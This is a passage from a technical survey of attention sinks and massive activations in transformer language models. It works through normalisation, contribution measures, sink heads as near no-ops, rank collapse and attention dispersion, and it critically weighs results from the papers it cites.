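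Mingjie Sun and colleagues also suggest why training might favour these tokens. Every later token can see the first one, and a delimiter carries little meaning that could be lost. They add that the few layers before the spike may allow attention to copy the token's meaning elsewhere. If so, some mixing has to happen early because the spike makes the token nearly useless as a source, but this remains a conjecture.

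### How normalisation turns a spike into a sink

Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length before it reaches an attention block, so the spike never arrives at full size. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, that length is 64 (the square root of 4,096), so no value can exceed 64 after rescaling. If two channels hold nearly all of a vector's length before rescaling, they still do afterwards, and every other channel shrinks to almost nothing.

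The four massive activations from the earlier Llama 2 7B example show how strong this effect is. The table assumes that the two largest belong to one token and the two smaller to the other. It ignores signs and the learned scaling factors.

| | First spike channel | Second spike channel | Typical other channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger spike, before | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Larger spike, after | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
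| Smaller spike, before | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Smaller spike, after | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

One spike is more than three times the size of the other, but the two tokens look almost identical after normalisation. Shangwen Sun and colleagues confirm this for Llama 2 7B. The vectors of different spike tokens point in clearly different directions before layer 2 adds the spike and in nearly the same direction afterwards.

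Because the normalised vector has only two sizeable entries, the spike token's key is approximately a fixed combination of two rows of the head's key matrix, whatever the text. Whether a head becomes a sink head depends on its queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest score almost every time. In other heads, the queries are about equally close to both, and the attention weights depend more on what the tokens mean.

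The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the others. Shangwen Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional projection of one head of each type, which distorts distances. But the scores that Mingjie Sun and colleagues recorded in Llama 2 7B are consistent with this step. From layer 3 on, the average score between two ordinary tokens is mostly negative, while scores for the two spike tokens are slightly positive. As in the ferry example, a gap of a few points is enough to give the spike tokens most of the weight.

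The order of events in Llama 2 7B also fits, since attention concentrates from the layer after the spike appears. But the Qwen3 model in *Before Attention Sinks Form* had sinks from layer 3 on for some prompts, whereas the spike in Qwen3 8B and 14B appears only in layer 7. If the spike forms at a similar depth in that model, those sinks came first and need another explanation. Models trained with other forms of normalisation can also have sinks without spikes, so spikes are the usual cause of sinks but not the only one.

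Normalisation also raises a difficulty for Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' account of the final layers, where many heads shift their attention from the sink to nearby tokens. They link this shift to the growth of ordinary tokens' vectors, which starts at about the middle of the stack and reduces the first token's vector from more than a thousand times as long as the others to less than ten times. But normalisation rescales each token separately, so this growth doesn't change the first token's key. In Llama 3 8B, which both groups studied, the spike is still present in the last attention block. Any heads that attend less to the sink before then do so while its key is still nearly constant, so the shift probably occurs because their query and key matrices differ from those in earlier layers.

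### A single layer or a single channel

Two other papers from 2026 give narrower accounts of where the spike comes from. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace it to one "massive emergence layer", which they find between layers 2 and 7 in ten models. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, it is layer 7. On their account, the first token's vector at this layer is concentrated in the channels that normalisation scales up most, so the feed-forward block receives a much larger input for this token than for the others and amplifies it further.

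Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the spike to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block. They fed Llama 3.2 1B sequences of five random tokens. At the input of the block that makes the spike, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894, while none of its other values reached 2. They then gave the block random vectors and moved the largest value of each into a chosen channel. Spikes appeared when that channel was 894, but not when it was either of two others. The block's weights explain why. When the value $x$ in this channel is large, the output is approximately

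$$F(\tilde h) \approx x^2\, y^*$$

where the vector $y^*$ depends only on the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column of $W_{\text{down}}$ supplies almost all of $y^*$, and the entries of this column already have the shape of the spike. The other five models each have a gating channel of their own, though two or three columns share the work in most of them. The triggering value is large and positive in the Llama models, and large and negative in the Qwen models.

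Both groups agree that an early feed-forward block produces the spike, and they often find it in the same layer of closely related models. For example, Shi and colleagues place it in layer 5 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and Mao and colleagues place it in layer 5 of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. However, Shi and colleagues find the spike in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, or layer 7 of the chat version, while Mao and colleagues find it in layer 2 of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Further training seems unlikely to move the spike by four layers, so the two groups may be using different criteria for where it begins. Their main disagreement is over the trigger, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a pattern over many heavily scaled channels and Mao and colleagues attribute to one channel.

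The claims of a single layer and a single channel both need qualification. The table above lists two spike-producing layers for Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the spike builds up in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. The evidence for a single channel is also incomplete. When Mao and colleagues varied the first token's value in channel 894 of Llama 3.2 1B, the token kept 89 per cent of the attention in the next layer at every setting from −2.5 upward, including zero, where $x^2$ is also zero. A strongly negative value cut the share to about 46 per cent, so the channel can suppress the sink, but the sink does not depend on a large positive value there.

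Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' derivation that SiLU changes its inputs little for spike tokens. On a scale where 1 means that SiLU's inputs and outputs point in the same direction, they measured a similarity of 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, the model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues analysed in most detail, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The objection affects the derivation more than the overall explanation, because the output grows with the square of the input along one direction with or without the assumption, and a single channel is a direction that lies along one axis.

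Shi and colleagues also report, but don't explain, that the first token develops massive values again in the last two layers. These values may be the cancellation itself, since a block that cancels a spike has to produce an output as large as the spike. In Qwen3 8B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues find the cancelling blocks in the last two layers as well.

### What the compression theorem proves

Researchers have also found that hidden states seem to "compress" in the middle layers. If we stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$ with one row per token, nearly all of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long vector is enough to produce this compression, so it doesn't necessarily mean that mixing has made the tokens alike.

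Let $M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token $i$ and the first token, and define the alignment as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

This is the share of the other tokens' energy that lies along the first token's direction. The theorem is a lower bound on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$, whose square is the energy along the strongest direction:

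$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

The energy of $X$ along the first token's direction is $M + \alpha R$, where $M$ comes from the first token and $\alpha R$ from the others. The energy along the strongest direction must be at least this large, which completes the proof.

Suppose the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, with an alignment of 0.1. Then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 99$, and the strongest direction holds at least

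$$\frac{10{,}000 + 9.9}{10{,}099} \approx 99.1\%$$

of the energy. With an alignment of zero, it would still hold 99.0 per cent, so the other tokens hardly affect the result. The same bound limits the entropy that researchers use to measure compression, which is low when a few directions hold most of the energy. Here it can be at most 0.09, compared with a maximum of 4.61 for 100 tokens.

The theorem therefore describes a matrix that includes the first token, and we can infer very little from it about whether the other tokens have become alike. It applies to the example whether the 99 ordinary tokens are all identical or share only their slight alignment with the first token and are otherwise at right angles to each other.

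| The other 99 tokens | Strongest direction, all 100 tokens | Strongest direction, first token removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at right angles | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| Identical | 99.1% | 100% |

Over-mixing would look like the second row, but the full matrix gives the same figure for both.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report entropies and singular values for the full matrix. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B, these closely match the values predicted from the first token's length, even with the alignment set to zero. This is strong evidence that the spike causes the measured compression. It removes a reason to think that the ordinary tokens have collapsed, but it doesn't show that they are still distinct. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length correlate at −0.9 with changes in entropy, as the theorem leads us to expect, and at 0.58 with changes in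 the sink rate, which no theorem guarantees.

The simplest test would be to delete the first row, along with the rows of any delimiters that carry spikes, and compute the entropy of the remaining rows. In the nearest published result, preventing the spike in Llama 3 8B kept the normalised entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02. The tokens were therefore not all alike, but preventing the spike also removed the sinks, so attention may have mixed the tokens differently than usual.

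Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on hidden states from every layer. The classifiers worked best at 25 to 75 per cent of depth, where compression is strongest. The ordinary tokens cannot all have collapsed to the same vector for every text, because the classifiers could not then have told the texts apart. Tokens within each text could still have become similar to one another, since the classifiers did not have to distinguish between them.

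The theorem assumes a single spike token, but many models have several. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that $n$ spike tokens could spread the energy over up to $n$ directions. In practice, the number of directions would probably still be close to one, since the hidden states of spike tokens point in nearly the same direction.

### What a constant sink can pass on

An attention head reads nearly the same vector from a spike token in every text, so it can move little information about the text from that token. In a model without a start marker, the first token could otherwise pass on which word came first, but the spike removes that information. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, and Shi and colleagues found that its first token's vector is still nearly the same for very different inputs once the spike has formed.

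A full stop's residual stream may still hold information about the preceding text, but normalisation shrinks that information while the spike lasts. In the Llama 2 7B example, an ordinary channel of the token with the smaller spike has a value of about 0.014 after normalisation, whereas an ordinary token's values have a root mean square of 1. A value matrix would have to amplify these channels enormously to recover a summary. This counts against the idea that late heads attend to a full stop with a spike to retrieve a summary of the preceding text. This argument does not apply to full stops without spikes, or to attention after the spike has gone, which in Llama 2 7B means only layer 32.

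The spike also limits what a token can take in. Adding an update of ordinary size to a vector with a length in the thousands hardly changes its direction, so the next block receives almost the same vector. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory and experiments, finding that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between sinks and ordinary tokens.

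A constant message can still be large. In Llama 2 7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." into the part from the two spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The spike tokens' part was nearly the same at every position, and very similar for other texts. Such a sink may add a sizeable vector to every token, as a broadcast sink does, but this vector hardly depends on the text, as the common summary in claim (b) must. The text can still affect how much weight a token gives to the sink, and therefore how much of the head's output comes from other tokens.

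## Contribution measures: how much attention writes into each token

A sink that contributes the same vector in every text can add a lot to each token or almost nothing, and its attention weight alone does not determine which. The effect also depends on the length of the sink's value vector and on whether it points the same way as the other value vectors, so that they add up, or against them, so that they partly cancel. The combined vector is then added to the residual stream, and if the residual stream is already much longer, even a large addition hardly changes the token. Researchers have added these factors to their measurements one at a time, and their estimates of how much context attention mixes into each token have mostly fallen as a result.

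### The length of what a token hands over

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the attention weight with the length of the vector that the weight produces. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the attention block's final matrix has mapped it into the residual stream. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ through one head is then

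$$\lVert A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$$

They called this norm-based analysis and applied it to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The separator tokens contributed little, despite receiving heavy attention. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to the separator is a way to do nothing, and it explains why changing the separator's weight had so little effect on BERT's loss in their study.

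Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention. They therefore contribute less to the output of attention in BERT, and attention maps do not show this difference. For most tokens, however, attention weights are a fair guide to contribution, because vector lengths within a head are typically within about 22 per cent of their average.

### The mixing ratio in BERT-type models

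A year later, the same group compared attention's output with what the token's vector already holds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each token's vector after an attention block into two parts. The part $x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}$ comes from other tokens through attention. The part $x_{i\leftarrow i}$ comes from the token itself, through the residual stream and through the attention it pays to itself. The mixing ratio is

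$$r_i = \frac{\lVert x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert x_{i\leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert + \lVert x_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The table gives the measure's average over all tokens and layers in BERT and in RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Each successive version of the measure includes more of the block.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
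| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The residual stream as well | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Normalisation as well | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual stream, because attention's output is much shorter than the vector it is added to. At a ratio of 18.8 per cent, the part from other tokens is about 0.23 times as long as the token's own part. If the two parts are at right angles, one attention block turns the token's vector by about 13 degrees.

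Small changes in each block can add up to a lot of mixing over the whole stack. The ratio was 37 per cent in the smallest BERT and 15 per cent in BERT-large, which has many more layers, so deeper models seem to mix less in each block.

The ratio was also higher in early layers than in late ones, the reverse of what the common description of depth suggests. Masked tokens, which hide the words BERT is trained to predict, were an exception. Their ratio in the middle and deep layers was 19 to 30 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. Models like Llama predict an unseen word at every position, so their tokens may resemble BERT's masked tokens more than its ordinary ones. The overall BERT figures could therefore underestimate late mixing in current language models.

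The mixing ratio also counts everything from other tokens as context. In a model with a causal mask, this would include the nearly constant vector from the first token. A high ratio would then not be good evidence of mixing, although a low ratio would still put an upper limit on how much mixing there is.

### Measurements in models with a causal mask

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended norm-based analysis to two small models with a causal mask, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. They also included the feed-forward blocks, which strengthened or weakened attention's contributions between particular kinds of word pairs, such as the pieces of a single word. The residual stream and the next normalisation step then cancelled much of the change. Their measure compares the pattern of contributions before and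 after each component, so it doesn't give the share that comes from other tokens.

For larger models, the closest thing to a mixing ratio comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. Using ten school maths problems, they measured the length of each attention block's output in Llama 3.1 70B as a fraction of the residual stream's length:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

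Here the attention block in layer $l$ adds $a_l$ to the vector $h_l$. The layers' contributions stayed fairly steady in the first half of the stack and fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention. They rose again only in the last few layers. The outputs of late layers also tended to point in the same direction as the existing vector, which suggests that these layers mostly strengthen what is already there.

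The fraction falls partly because the residual stream grows with depth, so an attention output of constant size makes up less of it. The fall still reflects a real loss of influence, because each block normalises the whole vector before using it, and the same addition therefore has less effect on what later blocks receive. The fraction also includes the token's own value and the sink's constant vector, so the rest of the text probably accounts for even less of the update.

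An output with a small norm can still be important. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer, the outputs of the layers after it changed little, but the prediction for the current token got worse by about as much as when they skipped an early layer. Skipping late layers at earlier positions hardly affected predictions at later positions. A late layer's output at a given position therefore seems to affect mainly the prediction at that position.

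### Sink heads and idle heads

*SinkRouter* (2026) applies the same comparison to single heads, dividing the length of each head's output by the length of the residual stream. In most layers, it finds much smaller outputs in heads that attend mainly to the start marker than in other heads, and it describes such heads as "near-silent".

However, a small output is usually a better sign that a model can do without a head than a large weight on the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding such heads in 14 models, based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs. For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The average length of a head's output vectors, relative to the other heads in its layer,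 worked best in 8 of the 14 models and was among the three best measures in 13. On average, they could zero more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's. Selecting by weight on the first token missed some of these heads, since a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

Barbero and colleagues counted 46 per cent of heads as strong sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in this test. If all of these were idle, it should be possible to remove far more than 12 per cent of heads. The comparison is rough, because 12 per cent is an average over models and the small losses from removing many heads add up. Even so, it suggests that many sink heads write something useful, at least for some tokens.

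Some heads may be idle only on certain texts. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code from GitHub. A count of sinks based only on Wikipedia articles would class this head as idle.

### The sink as a volume control

If the sink's value vector were exactly zero, its effect would be simple. Let token 1 be the sink, and let $p_{ij} = A_{ij}/(1-A_{i1})$ be the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Then

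$$o_i = (1-A_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i} p_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

The sink scales down the head's mixture of the other tokens without changing their relative proportions. In the ferry example, where "The" receives 0.866 of the weight, the head would write its usual mixture at 13.4 per cent of full strength. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and describes the factor $1-A_{i1}$ as an implicit gate. Each token has its own gate, so a head can write almost nothing at one token and much more at the next.

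An experiment on Mistral-7B shows how much the gate can matter. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) took the weight a head gave to its sinks and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. At the layers tested, this did more damage than setting the head's output to zero, which is strong evidence that these heads do not attend to the sink merely as a substitute for attending broadly.

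But the value vectors of real sinks are not exactly zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to a typical one in the same head, and the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model. The first token's vector also pointed slightly against the other value vectors. The paper interprets this as a learned subtraction, in which the head removes something from its output instead of only making it smaller.

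### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, developed a measure that includes direction. The contribution weight of token $j$ is the share of the output that its weighted value vector supplies in the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

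The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output $o_i$, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. A token's contribution is zero if this angle is 90° and negative if it is larger. The contributions add up to one because the weighted value vectors add up to $o_i$. In their main analysis, $o_i$ is the output of the whole attention block, so the measure also reflects how much each head matters within its layer.

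To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by it, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ones to zero, and recorded how much perplexity rose in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A good measure should separate tokens whose removal raises perplexity a lot from those whose removal raises it little. Contribution weights did better than attention weights and norm-based measures, and adding direction brought the largest single improvement.

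In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 71 per cent of the attention on average but supplies only 14 per cent of the output. The paper reports identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may have been copied by mistake. In the 1B model, the shares are 63 and 24 per cent.

The first token's attention weight explains only about 8 per cent of the variance in its contribution, while the length and direction of its value vector together explain about 73 per cent. For the other tokens, attention weight explains 45 per cent, and weight and direction together explain 83 per cent. The 8 per cent comes from data pooled over all heads and layers, which differ greatly in the length and direction of the first token's value vector. Within a single head, the weight still multiplies the contribution directly, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone go too far in concluding that the first token's contribution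 is independent of its attention weight.

The other tokens do not contribute evenly either. Excluding the first token, attention in Llama 3.1 8B has an average entropy of 2.61, equivalent to an even spread over about 14 tokens. The contributions have an average entropy of 2.27, equivalent to about 10 tokens. These averages cover all layers, so some layers could mix context more broadly.

A token with a low contribution can still be important. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded the sinks from their main removal test. When they included them, removing tokens in order of attention weight made the models collapse at once, because the sinks ranked highest. They treat this as a failure of attention weights. By the standard of their own test, however, the attention weights correctly ranked the sinks high, since removing them does great damage, while the contribution weights ranked them lower. Contribution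 measures a token's share of the output, which can be small even when the output would be quite different without that token.

### Shrinking the sink's value vector

The direction of the sink's value vector may explain why removing that vector does so much harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. The ordinary value vectors therefore share a direction, and the sink's points slightly away from it.

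Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether this matters by shrinking the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30, while computing each head's attention weights as usual. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the sink only absorbed unneeded weight, a shorter vector should do no harm, and at zero length, weight on the sink would reduce a head's output without adding anything to it.

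They explain the result as a loss of cancellation. A head that has nothing to add still gives small weights to many ordinary tokens. The values of these tokens share a direction, so their contributions add up along it, and the sink's opposing vector cancels part of the sum. In a plot of one head's outputs, the short outputs lay outside the range of directions typical of ordinary values, and they moved inside it when the sink's value was set to zero. The plot illustrates the geometry well but is weak evidence that the model needs it, because without the sink's vector an output is just a weighted average of ordinary values and has to point in roughly the same direction as they do.

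The rise in perplexity is better evidence that the vector is useful, but it doesn't show that cancellation is the reason. Shrinking the vector also removes a nearly constant addition to every token, and later blocks may depend on that addition. Removing only the part of the sink's vector that opposes the other tokens would separate the two explanations.

### How the sink changes the length of the output

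Cunningham and Muça Cirone also give a formula for the length of a head's output. Let $a$ be the weight on the sink and $s$ the length of its value vector. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the weighted average of the other values, and $\gamma$ the inner product of the sink's vector with that average. Then

$$\lVert o_i\rVert \approx \sqrt{a^2s^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2}$$

This follows from writing the output as $a$ times the sink's vector plus $1-a$ times the average of the others, and expanding the square. With $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and a cosine of −0.2, $\gamma$ is −0.04. The table compares this sink with one whose value is zero. The last column gives the output's component along the average of the other tokens, which is the drift the sink is supposed to cancel.

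| Weight on the sink | Output length | Output length with a zero sink value | Part along the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.04 |

The output is shortest at a sink weight of about 0.93, not at 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute this to the sink's opposing direction, but the formula puts the minimum at a weight below 1 even when the sink is at right angles to the other values. The minimum length is then 0.196, at a weight of about 0.96. Opposition lowers that length only slightly, to 0.185.

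With these numbers, the opposing sink makes the output longer than a zero sink value would whenever the sink weight exceeds two thirds. A zero vector would therefore be better for strong sinks if the goal were only to write as little as possible. At every weight between 0 and 1, the opposing sink reduces the part of the output along the other tokens' average, which changes the output's direction. At a weight of 0.93, that part has nearly vanished, and most of the remainder is the sink's own constant vector.

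The formula treats $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ as constants for each head, although they are only approximately constant. Straight-line fits across heads that made this assumption explained most of the variation in most layers. But $\kappa$ depends on how broadly a head attends. If the remaining weight goes to one ordinary token, $\kappa$ is 1. If it is split evenly over ten tokens whose values have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.2, their differences partly cancel, and $\kappa$ falls to 0.53. The inner product $\gamma$ stays at −0.04 because all ten values oppose the sink equally. The output is then shortest at a sink weight of 0.8, where its length is 0.155. Opposition therefore matters more when a head spreads its remaining weight over many tokens, which is the case that the account of drift describes.

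### How close a sink head comes to a no-op

A typical sink head is a near no-op in the size of its output, but not in its function. With the numbers above, a head that gives the sink 80 per cent of its weight writes less than a quarter of what it would write without the sink. Yet the small vector from the sink changes the direction of the output, and the model predicts worse without that vector. Su and colleagues' survey lists the no-op theory and the idea of sinks as an implicit bias as separate explanations. A short, nearly constant vector that opposes the other values fits both, because it keeps the output small while adding almost the same correction at every token.

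Results from models that process sound and video as well as text also suggest that small sink vectors have a function. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) suppressed the sink pattern by zeroing the strongest channel of the sink's keys, and the models did worse on two audio-visual benchmarks. Turning head outputs toward the sink's value vector improved performance. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the values of broadcast sinks are not small and can dominate the output at many positions.

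Small outputs can also add up across heads and layers. Suppose all 512 heads in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B put 80 per cent of their attention weight on the sink. With the same numbers as before, the part of each head's output that comes from the other tokens would have length 0.2. If these parts were all at right angles to one another, their sum would have length 4.5, about the same as for 20 heads at full strength. If they all pointed the same way, the sum would have length 102. Many weak outputs could therefore build up a property that many tokens share, if the heads write it in a similar direction.

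## Theory: why a deep model would limit mixing

Each transformer layer after the first works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. If attention averaged over many tokens in each of dozens of layers, the tokens' vectors could become too similar for the model to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks protect models from this over-mixing. There are good mathematical reasons to expect a deep model to limit mixing somehow, but weaker ones to expect it to need sinks to do so.

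### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied transformers stripped down to their attention blocks. These have no feed-forward blocks and no residual connections, the additions that carry each token's old vector forward. To measure how much the tokens differ, Dong and colleagues stack their vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and subtract the one row $x$ that comes closest to all of them:

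$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$$

If this remainder is zero, all tokens have the same vector and the matrix has rank one, which is why researchers speak of rank collapse. For a stack of $L$ layers with one head each, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{L})\rVert \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^{0})\rVert^{3^L}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weight matrices. In a single layer, the new remainder is at most $c$ times the cube of the old one. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125, then 0.002, and then less than a hundred-millionth. With a starting value of 2, it rises to 8 and then 512, so the theorem guarantees collapse only if the tokens are fairly alike to begin with or the weights are small. Real models collapse more readily than this. Dong and colleagues ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT and two related models,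 and the tokens rapidly became alike once they removed the residual connections.

The cube comes from a feedback loop. Similar tokens have similar queries, so they attend in nearly the same way and receive nearly the same average, which makes them even more similar.

Token representations can collapse even when attention is uneven, as long as all tokens distribute their attention in the same way. Suppose a model has no residual connections. With a perfect sink, every token puts all its attention on the first token, so they all receive the same value vector and the collapse is complete after one layer. If they put 80 per cent there and the value matrices leave vectors unchanged, the largest distance between the first token and any other shrinks to at most a fifth of its previous value in each layer. Sinks can therefore protect against collapse only in a model with a residual stream, where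 a token that receives almost nothing new keeps the information it already had.

### What the rest of the architecture changes

Residual connections let a token's vector bypass any attention block. Dong and colleagues write the output as a sum over paths, each passing through at most one head per layer. The path that bypasses every layer preserves the token's starting vector. They prove that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the remainder is at least as large at the output as at the input, whatever the depth. Training is not guaranteed to reach such settings, but the three models did avoid rapid collapse with their residual connections in place.

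Dong and colleagues also found that short paths accounted for most of the performance of small trained models. One of these models had six layers with two heads each, which gives 12 paths through a single head and 64 through six heads. It was trained to memorise random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences. Samples of single-head paths reached an accuracy above 80 per cent, while long paths did little better than guessing. If large language models resemble these small ones, most context reaches a token in few attention steps, much as the word "dishonest" does in the construction described earlier.

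Feed-forward blocks slow the collapse if they magnify differences between tokens. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) showed that normalisation can prevent collapse, depending on the learned weights, whereas Dong and colleagues had concluded that it makes no difference. Wu's group studied single-head networks, again without residual connections, using the kind of normalisation found in Llama models. The tokens still collapse under certain starting conditions if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but with other value matrices they can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full.

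The causal mask doesn't prevent collapse either. Dong and colleagues' proof requires every token to attend to every other, but Wu and colleagues need only one token whose information can reach all the rest. Under a causal mask, this is the first token. Without normalisation, the differences between tokens after $t$ layers are then at most

$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{r})^{t/r}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the smallest weight on any pair of tokens that the mask allows, and $r$ is the number of steps the first token needs to reach all others, which is 1 for an ordinary causal mask. Wu and colleagues infer that sharply focused attention slows the collapse, because it makes $\epsilon$ smaller. But the formula only gives a minimum speed for the collapse. With a perfect sink, the tokens become identical after one layer, even though $\epsilon$ is zero and the formula therefore doesn't guarantee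 any collapse.

### How longer texts blunt attention

Rank collapse comes from depth. A related problem, representational collapse, comes from the length of the text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) introduced it to explain why language models fail at simple copying and counting tasks. Take a text that ends with the same token twice, and make the part before these two tokens longer and longer. Representational collapse occurs when the final vectors of the last two tokens come closer together than some small distance $\Delta$:

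$$\lVert h_n^{L} - h_{n-1}^{L}\rVert < \Delta$$

Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the matrix of token vectors is within $\Delta/2$ of one in which every row is the average token, no two tokens are more than $\Delta$ apart. The converse does not hold, because the last two tokens can be nearly identical while the others remain distinct.

Long texts also make softmax attention less sharp. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that if the highest and lowest scores in a row of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, every weight in the row lies between

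$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If $\delta$ cannot exceed some fixed limit, all the attention weights approach zero as the text grows, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. They prove that such a limit exists for every head that can attend to the whole text, if the vocabulary is finite and the model's blocks are continuous functions. With a finite vocabulary, the starting vectors lie in a bounded region, and neither averaging nor a continuous feed-forward block can spread them without limit.

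In a small test, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and name its class. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items to 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

They also measured $\delta$ in Gemma 7B on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.82 across heads and ranged from 0.09 to 32.74. The next table shows what this average allows if one token has the highest score and all others have the lowest.

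| Tokens in the text | Highest possible weight at δ = 5.82 | δ needed for a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 8.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 12.9 |

These limits apply to sinks too. A head with the average $\delta$ could have a strong sink on a short text but not on a long one, which may partly explain why Gu and colleagues found lower sink rates in longer texts. As the sink's share of the attention shrinks, more goes to ordinary tokens, and the head is no longer close to a no-op.

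But dispersion can be very slow. A tenfold increase in length raises the $\delta$ needed to keep a given weight on one token by only 2.3. At the highest $\delta$ in Gemma 7B, a head could keep a weight of 0.8 on one token in a text of about 40 trillion tokens.

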